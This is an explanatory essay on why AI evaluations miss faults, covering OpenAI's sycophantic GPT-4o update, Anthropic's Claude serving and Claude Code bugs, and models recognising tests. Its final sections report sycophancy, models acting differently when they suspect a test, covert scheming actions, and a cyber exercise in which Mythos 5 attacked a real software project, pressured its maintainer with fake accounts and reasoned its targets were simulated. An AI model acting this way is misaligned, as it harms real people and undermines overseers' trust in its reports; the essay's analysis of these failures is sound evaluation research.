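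OpenAI's staff watched usage and feedback for two days, while users complained online. One had mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt. This was quick because it required no retraining, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that a system prompt affects replies less than further training does. OpenAI began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the earlier version first, and paying users got it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025).

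The earlier version, known as GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but left some in place. Similarly, an A/B test can't reveal a fault that both versions share to the same degree.

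### Why a trial on live users missed it

OpenAI's A/B test measured how users reacted to HH's replies, not how flattering the replies were. The test ran in the live product with real users before release, so unrealistic inputs can't explain why it missed the fault. A small sample probably can't either. The rule of three matters for rare failures, but this one was common enough for users to notice over a weekend, so even a small trial must have produced many flattering replies.

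Later, while preparing GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, OpenAI took a random sample of replies from early A/B tests and measured how often they were sycophantic. The rate was 69% lower than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% lower for paying users. The same measurement would very likely have exposed the sycophancy in the April update, because it was so widespread.

Another weakness of the measures OpenAI used was that they included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also helped train the update. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a trial that counts them, even if its advice has not improved.

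Meta's experience shows why it helps to judge a model by something other than its training reward. Meta released eight versions of its social chatbot and compared each with the existing version in a seven-day A/B test. Its model of user preferences predicted a clear success for one version, V12, and scored its replies higher in more than 70% of comparisons, but engagement fell in the live test. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited flaws in the preference model, and they capped later versions' win rates at 65%. The A/B test revealed the fault because it measured what people did. It would not have revealed flattery that kept people chatting, because Meta's goal was engagement.

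Return visits are ambiguous for the same reason. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month as they used ChatGPT daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more, so this doesn't show that heavy use harmed them. Even so, a rise in daily visits isn't good evidence that a new version is helping people.

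In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Some evidence on whether a longer trial would have helped comes from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a suspicion without evidence or writing every message in a romantic dispute. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

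Ratings were well below average in conversations that showed, often through the user's expressions of regret, that the user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted. They stayed above average where users had come to believe something false. With more time, some people may come to regret following bad advice, but those who still believe the flattery will probably keep approving of it. The study can't show that the distortion caused the high ratings, since people chose whether to rate and each rating covered a whole conversation. But the April update could have passed again even in an A/B test that ran for months, if the test measured only thumbs ratings and visits.

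Adding a sycophancy test would not have guaranteed a better result. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what such a test would have shown. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* describes two tests that ranked the same models in opposite order. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic on the first and the least on the second. The first test mainly checks whether a model gives in to a user's factual claims, so a model could pass it and still praise someone for stopping their medication.

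### Was it a failure of judgement?

The programmer Simon Willison argues in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting evaluations and A/B tests over the people who had talked to the model when it decided to launch. OpenAI itself called the launch "the wrong call". Sycophancy was a known risk. The Model Spec already discouraged it, and Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. Some OpenAI staff had also warned that relying too much on user preferences could make a model unsafe, according to *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report from December 2025.

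Lambert is more sympathetic. He writes that new models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down, and that OpenAI had many favourable measurements to weigh against a feeling. That feeling was weaker evidence if the same testers had often disliked versions that turned out fine. OpenAI's account doesn't include that record, so it is hard to judge how unreasonable the decision looked at the time.

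The earlier decision to review updates without measuring sycophancy is harder to defend. OpenAI had written that its models should not flatter people, and it could have foreseen that rewarding them for pleasing users might undermine that rule. A sycophancy score would also have given the testers evidence beyond their own unease to weigh against the A/B results.

Some people in the industry suspected that OpenAI had wanted the flattery because it kept users coming back. Lambert rejected this in May 2025, writing that retention wasn't a concern for the people who train models' behaviour. The New York Times investigation weakens that defence, since it found that the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI by April. It doesn't show that anyone intended the model to flatter people, but the company had a commercial reason to believe the A/B test.

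### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its review and treat behaviour problems, including problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would give spot checks more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a version before release, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

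The promise to measure sycophancy is the easiest to check. By August 2025 OpenAI had an offline evaluation using messages that resembled real traffic, a step towards its later practice of replaying real conversations. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on it, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o, where lower is better. But OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so a good offline result could partly reflect training to score well with the grader. The drop in sycophancy measured in live traffic is better evidence, although that measurement could also miss flattery the grader doesn't detect. In October OpenAI added more evaluations, including one for emotional reliance.

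It is harder for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI now gives testers' judgement more weight, because the public doesn't see most of the versions a company rejects. OpenAI did continue to train on users' preferences. The software that chose which GPT-5 model would answer a question was trained partly on those preferences, and the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers kept using them in later updates because GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026, had been so popular.

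The newsletter Platformer reported in December 2025 that reducing sycophancy had lowered engagement, and that OpenAI had spent much of the second half of the year trying to raise it again without bringing back the old problems. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and circulated a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Altman's instructions for improving ChatGPT, in a memo quoted by the Journal, included "better use of user signals".

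## Faults in serving Claude that evaluations did not catch

In August 2025 some of Anthropic's Claude models began giving worse answers, although nobody had changed their weights. OpenAI's faulty update had put a new model into ChatGPT, which the company could compare with the old one. Claude's faults were in the servers that run the models and in the software that passes requests to them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three faults overlapped and why the company's tests missed them.

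Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each kind needs its own code. It sells access directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The same weights therefore run on several systems, which should all give equally good answers. In the formula B = f(M, S, C), M had not changed. The formula has no separate term for the servers, so a developer who tests only the model and its scaffold can miss a fault in the servers.

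### How Claude picks the next word

A language model writes one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word. The model gives each possible next token i a score, z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

T is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the most probable token. Otherwise, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling.

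At each point in a response, thousands of possible next tokens would make no sense, and together they have some chance of being chosen. Anthropic excludes most of them by keeping only the most likely tokens, whose probabilities add up to 0.99 or 0.999. This requires a top-k operation, which finds the k most likely tokens. An exact search used to be slow because a Claude model is spread over tens of chips or more. On Google's chips, Anthropic therefore used an approximate version that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens.

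### Three overlapping faults

The first fault began on 5 August, when a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers that the company was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens, including short requests that belonged elsewhere. Those requests got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread work across its servers unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

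About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A share that large is possible even with a low error rate, because people send many messages. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of going astray, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of being affected:

1 − (1 − 0.008)^45 ≈ 0.30

The requests weren't independent. Once the wrong server had answered a message, it usually received the follow-ups too, so some people had a run of bad replies while others had none. The error was much rarer on other companies' cloud services. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google's.

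The second fault came from a bad configuration that Anthropic installed on its Google chips on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that rarely fits, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes a notice in which Anthropic said that a rollout of its serving software had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, ending on 28 August. These dates match those of the corrupted output, which continued in Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic had apparently reversed the change for Opus 4.1 but left it in place for Sonnet 4.

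The third fault was in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. In December 2024 Anthropic had noticed that its software on Google's chips sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler ran some steps at 32 bits to save time. Numbers that differ at 32 bits, such as 0.4012 and 0.4009, can round to the same value at 16 bits. Two steps could therefore rank different tokens highest, which sometimes caused the most probable token to be dropped.

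Anthropic added a workaround, and on 26 August 2025 replaced it with what it believed was a proper fix. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in the approximate top-k operation, which returned completely wrong tokens for some models and some batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). Suppose a model is completing "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 97%. If the top-k operation drops "Paris", the software has to choose from the tokens that share the remaining 3%.

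The compiler fault was hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. They confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. On 9 September, Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had resolved this fault and the routing error. Three days later it added that the compiler fault had also affected Opus 3, an older model since retired. Users' complaints about Opus 3 had led the engineers to the fault in that model.

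### How a serious fault disappears in an average

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations on changes like these, had engineers spot-check replies, and released the changes to small canary groups first. Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't initially tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month.

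A made-up example shows why a benchmark could miss the routing error. Suppose a request that reaches the wrong server is 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. If this happens to 0.8% of requests, average accuracy falls by

0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points

A test that samples 1,000 questions from a model with a true accuracy of 70% has a standard error, the typical size of its random error, of

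√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0145

or about 1.5 points. The fall is roughly a ninth of that. To bring it to the edge of statistical significance by comparing one run before the fault with one after it, using fresh questions each time, Anthropic would need about 630,000 questions per run. Even when 16% of requests go astray, the average falls by only 3.2 points, which two runs of 1,000 questions could easily miss.

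Testing each kind of server separately would take far fewer questions. With 1,000 questions sent directly to the long-input servers and 1,000 to the ordinary ones, the full 20-point gap would appear, at about ten times the standard error of the difference. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems to catch errors like this one. If those evaluations pool the results from all servers, they will dilute the effect of such errors in the same way.

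Real evaluations are often noisier than this example, especially for agents. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at a coding benchmark and found that the score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they picked. Scores also depend on the computers that run the test. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an Anthropic experiment in which scores on another coding benchmark differed by 6 points between the setups with the least and the most computing resources.

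Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake. An agent that puts a stray character into a program may see the error message and correct it, so the benchmark records a success and the user notices only that the work took longer. Checking directly for the symptom can be far more sensitive than a benchmark. Thai characters almost never belong in an English answer, so even a few suggest a fault. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

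The complaints were also confusing, because each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on each platform. When complaints spiked on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. Privacy rules limited when engineers could read conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of heavy demand. Outsiders can't check that in general, but its explanation for these faults is convincing, because putting Thai words into English answers is not a plausible way to save money.

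### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Complaints about Claude Code grew again in early 2026. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the product. This time the fault was in the scaffold, the S in the formula, while the servers were working properly and the API was unaffected.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning had sometimes made the program look frozen. Users soon said that it seemed less intelligent. They could change the setting, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April.

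The second change, on 26 March, was meant to reduce the processing needed to resume an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic stores a processed copy of the conversation, but the copy expires after an hour without activity, and the servers then have to process everything again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that for a very long session this could use up a significant share of a user's allowance. Engineers therefore decided to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again on every later turn. Claude had less and less record of what it had been trying to do, and became forgetful and repetitive.

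Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal-only, had hidden it. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April.

Anthropic's report describes sessions left idle for an hour as a corner case, but Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he read it, and he estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. He may not be typical, but a tester who starts a fresh session and works straight through will never trigger the bug, however realistic the prompts are. This is covariate shift in how long the user was away, which a list of test prompts doesn't record.

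The third change was an instruction in the system prompt, added on 16 April, to keep text between tool uses to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and this time they used a wider range of tests. On one test, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each did 3% worse with the instruction, so the engineers withdrew it on 20 April.

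That 3% drop is weaker evidence than it looks. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that differences of two or three points on coding benchmarks may be noise, and if a company runs enough evaluations, one of them will probably show a drop by chance. Two models showed the same drop, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation, but Anthropic didn't say how often it had repeated the test. Withdrawing the instruction was sensible anyway, since doing so had little downside.

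The six faults reached users for different reasons:

| Fault | Days until fixed | Why testing didn't prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 30, plus two weeks to reach every platform | Affected under 1% of requests at first |
| Corrupted output | 3 to 8, depending on the model | Rare, and Claude often recovered |
| Compiler error | 9 to 17, depending on the model | Appeared only under some conditions |
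| Lower default effort | 34 | Tests showed a small loss, which Anthropic accepted |
| Deleted reasoning | 15 | Needed a session left idle for an hour |
| Word limits | 4 | The first set of evaluations was too narrow |

Anthropic's tests had shown that Claude was slightly less intelligent and much faster at medium effort, so InfoQ isn't quite right that the company's evaluations and internal use failed to catch any of the three changes in 2026. The company misjudged whether its users would prefer intelligence or speed, and a more sensitive benchmark wouldn't have helped with that.

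In April Anthropic could confirm immediately that its servers were unaffected. The checks it promised in 2025 may have made this possible, but they didn't cover the product built on top of the servers. It has now promised to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, run broad evaluations for every change to its system prompt, and release changes more gradually when they might make the model less capable. As in 2025, Anthropic said users' reports had allowed it to find the faults. Such reports are less likely when nobody is watching the agent work. A user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that in an automated pipeline a drop in quality may not show until several tasks later.

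The April account may also be incomplete. According to VentureBeat, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude was increasingly editing code before researching it. She dated the decline to February, before any of the three changes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that a February change had hidden the model's reasoning from view without reducing it. But he also said that a new default on 9 February, which let Opus 4.6 adjust how much it reasoned, had probably affected what users saw. Anthropic didn't discuss the new default in its report.

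### What outside tests can detect

Users who suspect that a model has got worse often turn to benchmarks, which can mislead them. On 12 April the company BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its test and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. VentureBeat reported a rebuttal by the researcher Paul Calcraft, who pointed out that the first result came from six tasks and the second from 30, and that on the six shared tasks the score had dropped by only about two points. The drop also doesn't fit well with the timing of the problems in Claude Code, because by 12 April Anthropic had fixed the first two and had not yet introduced the third.

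Repeating the same test every day avoids part of this problem. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tests models from seven companies on about 105 short questions, daily for most models and less often for the expensive ones. The tasks include naming a bird from a photograph, planning a route on a transit map and decoding a cipher. A full run costs less than $50. Between 17 and 31 August 2026, the scores fluctuated enough to change the models' ranking, but no model's score rose or fell steadily.

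Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that models may be both improving and degrading after release. Their data don't establish this, because they report no error bars or significance tests. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%, a gap of about one answer. For a model scoring 73% on 105 questions, chance alone could produce a standard error of up to

√(0.73 × 0.27 / 105) ≈ 0.043

or 4.3 points. The real figure is probably lower, since a question that a model always gets right, or always gets wrong, adds no noise from day to day. At the upper limit, a score would have to fall by about 12 points between one day and the next to stand out. The two DeepSeek models fluctuated most, but they took only the text questions, about a third of the total, so one would expect their scores to be noisier.

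An earlier trial run was more suggestive. GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75%, on 26 July and did slightly worse the next day. On 29 July OpenAI announced that it had altered the model after release. The change may have caused the dip, but OpenAI presented it as an improvement, and scores usually fall after a record high because a record is partly luck.

GardenBench would be more useful for detecting lasting changes, because averaging two weeks of daily scores on each side of a suspected change would reduce the smallest fall it could detect from 12 points to about 3. It would still have missed most of the faults in Claude. When 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong server, an average of fewer than one of its 105 daily requests would have been affected. It also calls models through the API, so it would not have detected the three changes to Claude Code. And because it marks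 a correct answer wrong if the model adds an explanation, an instruction to be brief could raise a model's score while making it worse at programming.

Outside testers may not know which model answered them. When Anthropic's filters flagged a prompt to its Fable 5 model, for example for concerning cybersecurity, the company's own apps could pass the prompt to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a log and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to separate the two models' work.

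There are cheaper ways to learn only that something has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve particular models, and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. Over more than four months, they identified 37 suspected changes. They estimated that checking one model hourly would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a small benchmark. However, most endpoints don't reveal these probabilities.

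Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoided this problem by searching for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one of the two tokens stops appearing. In 23 days they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

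Neither method shows whether the answers got better or worse, so a harmless upgrade raises the same alarm as a fault. A fault that affects few requests is also hard for them to detect. The second method sends 15 requests per check. In early August 2025, when Anthropic was misrouting some requests, a check would have had about an 11% chance of including at least one of them, if each request had an independent 0.8% chance of reaching the wrong server.

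## How models behave when they recognise a test

Newer language models often notice when a test is staged. OpenAI wrote in December 2026 that the clues include inconsistent replies from tools, artificial data and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. If a model recognises a test and acts differently, the result may not predict its behaviour in live use, even when the developer has matched the inputs, the software and the length of the task.

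### Recognising, saying and acting

Researchers use different methods to measure whether a model can tell that it is in a test, whether it says so without prompting, and whether it acts differently as a result. For the first, they ask the model. For the second, they search its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Neither method shows that recognising the test changed the model's behaviour. To test for that, researchers need to vary what they tell the model about its situation while keeping the task the same.

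The first two measures, searching a model's reasoning and questioning it afterwards, can give very different results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through simulated cybersecurity exercises that were really alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of the model's answers identified an alignment test. The 45% may overstate how often this recognition influenced the model during the task, because the question itself prompts the model to look for a hidden purpose.

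Models seem to be getting better at recognising tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) cites an early measurement by Needham and colleagues (2025), among other evidence, for the view that more capable models are also more aware of their situation. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the older model was already highly aware, sometimes without saying so.

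A simple formula shows when recognition matters. Let b be the way a model reads its situation, for example as ordinary work or as a test of obedience, and let s(b) be its success rate when it reads it that way. If the tasks are otherwise alike, its average success rates in testing and in live use are

R_test = Σ P(b | test) × s(b)

R_live = Σ P(b | live) × s(b)

A model that can tell testing from live use has different probabilities in the two lines. But if s(b) is the same for every b, the rates are still equal and the awareness does no harm. What the model writes about its situation is only indirect evidence of b.

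### The fear that models behave better in tests

The main worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. An earlier experiment shows why researchers take this seriously. OpenAI trained two of its models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before they acted. The measured rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task, then fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

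That is about a 30-fold reduction, but OpenAI warned that the models' increased awareness might have confounded it. The training could have made the models more honest or just better at noticing when someone was checking, and the scores would look the same either way.

### Six models that did worse in the test

OpenAI has since compared test results directly with live behaviour and found a difference in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied agents on long tasks in which a warning, restriction or other sign of danger appears partway through and the agent has to decide whether to heed it.

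Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a comparison between a test called "Respect warnings" and similar decisions in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The comparison matched cases by the kind of decision the agent faced, so the live cases were not copies of the test cases. All six models succeeded less often in the test than in live use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

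In most test cases (57.0% to 83.7%, depending on the model), the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated. They also wrote this in 4.6% to 23.5% of live cases, where it was false.

Those false alarms deserve more attention because live use is much more common than testing. Suppose a model faces 10,000 such decisions in tests and a million in live use. Even with the highest test rate and the lowest live rate in the study, it would correctly suspect a test 8,370 times and wrongly suspect one 46,000 times. A model that acts less carefully whenever it suspects a test would therefore do so mostly with real users.

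### What the model thinks the test is for

Hsu and Arnesen attribute the gap to models guessing the wrong purpose for the test. When the model worked out that it was supposed to respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it instead took the test to be about resisting prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, it succeeded 22.8% of the time. The overall success rate was 46.1%.

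An agent about to delete an old folder might find a note saying that nobody should touch it until a backup finishes. In ordinary work the note is a good reason to wait. But an agent that suspects a test of prompt injection may decide that someone planted the note to distract it, and delete the folder to show that it can't be fooled. It would then fail a test that was actually checking whether it would wait for the backup.

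These percentages alone don't show that the guesses caused the failures. Perhaps some warnings were badly written, so that models both misread the purpose and ignored the warning. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

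The intervention is good evidence that a model's idea of the purpose can change what it does. It is weaker evidence that awareness alone does nothing. Most of the models' test attempts already mentioned an evaluation, so the models may have learned little from the announcement. A stronger check would be to make the same announcement in cases that models normally take for real work.

The formula above shows how a wrong guess can produce a gap without any difference in how the model responds to a given reading. Suppose a model respects 70% of warnings when it takes them at face value and 25% when it suspects a prompt injection test. If it has that suspicion in 40% of test cases and 5% of live ones, its success rates are

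R_test = 0.60 × 70% + 0.40 × 25% = 52%

R_live = 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 25% ≈ 68%

With these invented numbers the test understates live performance by 16 points.

Wrong guesses probably don't explain all of the real gap. If every test attempt had succeeded as often as those with the right guess, the overall rate would have risen by about 15 points, from 46.1% to 61.3%. That would close the smallest gaps but leave much of the largest, which is 37.4 points. This calculation is rough, because the models with the largest gaps also stated wrong purposes most often and would have gained more than the average. The test warnings may also have been harder to handle than the ones in Codex, because developers build tests like this one to bring out a known fault.

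Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that their matching is approximate and that six models are too few for broad conclusions. OpenAI later summarised the result as one about models that do a lot of metagaming, its word for reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen. A model that rarely does this might show no gap, or a gap in the opposite direction.

OpenAI found that models with better test scores tended to do better in live use, and argues that the test remains useful for comparing models. That seems right for large differences in score. But the gap between test and live results varied by 27 points across models. Two models that respect warnings equally often in live use could therefore have test scores 27 points apart, and a developer choosing between versions could easily pick the wrong one.

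Telling every model the correct purpose would not be much of a solution either. The scores would rise, perhaps close to the live figures, but the test would then measure how well an agent respects warnings after being told that warnings are what matters, which users don't tell it.

### A test that reached a real project

A model can also mistake something real for part of a test. AISI ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times across seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

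The models were doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the agents access to the real internet and turned off the safeguards against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests under permissive conditions to learn what models are capable of. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs.

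In the worst of these runs, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer rejected the code. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the designers of the exercise had invented them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, in August, the institute was still unsure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. If an honest mistake about the facts caused the behaviour, correcting the facts should have stopped it.

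### Correcting the facts

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident. On a long task, software regularly replaces the record of an agent's work with a shorter summary, because the record becomes too long for the model to process at once. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They reworded the parts that wrongly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the evaluation and that the agent was on the real internet.

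The researchers replayed the run from each edited summary. In some replays they let the agent carry on, with another program imitating the internet so that nothing could reach anyone, and in others they stopped and asked the model about its situation. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, ranging from no clarifications to 16.

With about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the task, but the clarifications didn't change its behaviour. Even with all 16, it continued in all 25 replays. By the rule of three, the upper bound on how often it would have stopped is about 12%. The researchers counted preparing for an attack as continuing, so not every replay necessarily ended with a completed attack.

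An instruction worked much better than the facts had. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the agent not to attack, it continued in three of 25 replays, down from 25. That is still too many for an agent with a plain prohibition in its own notes, but it shows that an instruction could usually stop Mythos 5. The drop suggests that the model gave more weight to the rules of the exercise than to the consequences outside it. That would make some sense if it was trained on many exercises with rules and few with consequences, but the researchers didn't have the details of its training, so this remains a guess.

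In the replays, the researchers told the model that the maintainer was real, which was false. A model that recognised the simulation could therefore have had a good reason to ignore the clarifications. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays because it recognised simulations too often. They think the problem was small for Mythos 5, which in their other tests rarely wrote that its tool results were fake. The original attack was on a real project, which also makes it hard to dismiss the replays as play-acting.

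Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The institute compared seven models and found that six often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

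That result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the clear mismatch between words and actions remained in three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A model's answer to a direct question is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave during a task, and the answer itself may change if the question is worded differently.

### Reasons that all pointed the same way

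Mythos 5 often insisted, for bad reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, but plenty of human programmers use Claude and keep such a file. In 12%, it cited dates in 2026 as evidence that the world was fake, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the agent to continue. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish the task.

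The researchers' explanation fits the results better than a less sinister alternative, though they describe their evidence about training as indirect. The alternative is that nearly everything in a capture-the-flag exercise is simulated, so a model could start with a strong and usually correct expectation that the next thing will be too. That would produce errors in one direction without any motive. But it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, when the evidence didn't support this, or the replays in which the model said, when asked, that the target was real.

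How reasonable the mistake was also depends on what the testers had told the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems during exercises. In those cases, the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of a configuration error. One case involved an early version of Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, when Anthropic later questioned the model, it described the real machine as a target built for the exercise 79% of the time, as a real machine that was part of the exercise 21% of the time, and never as a machine belonging to an outsider.

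Opus 4.6 had also tried to abandon the task eight times before the attack, and Anthropic was less worried by this case than by the others. Opus 4.6 could rely on a false statement from its testers, whereas Mythos 5 received realistic information to the contrary in the clarified replays of the AISI incident and still continued.

Bad reasoning of this kind can also mislead a monitor that trusts the agent's account of its situation. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in the AISI incident immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, however, an automated monitor that reviewed records afterwards would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

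### Better behaviour or better recognition

To find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual, the institute gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a clearly stated target. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it held back, the main explanation found in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to attack an outsider | Stated that its tool results were fake | Main reason for holding back |
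|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
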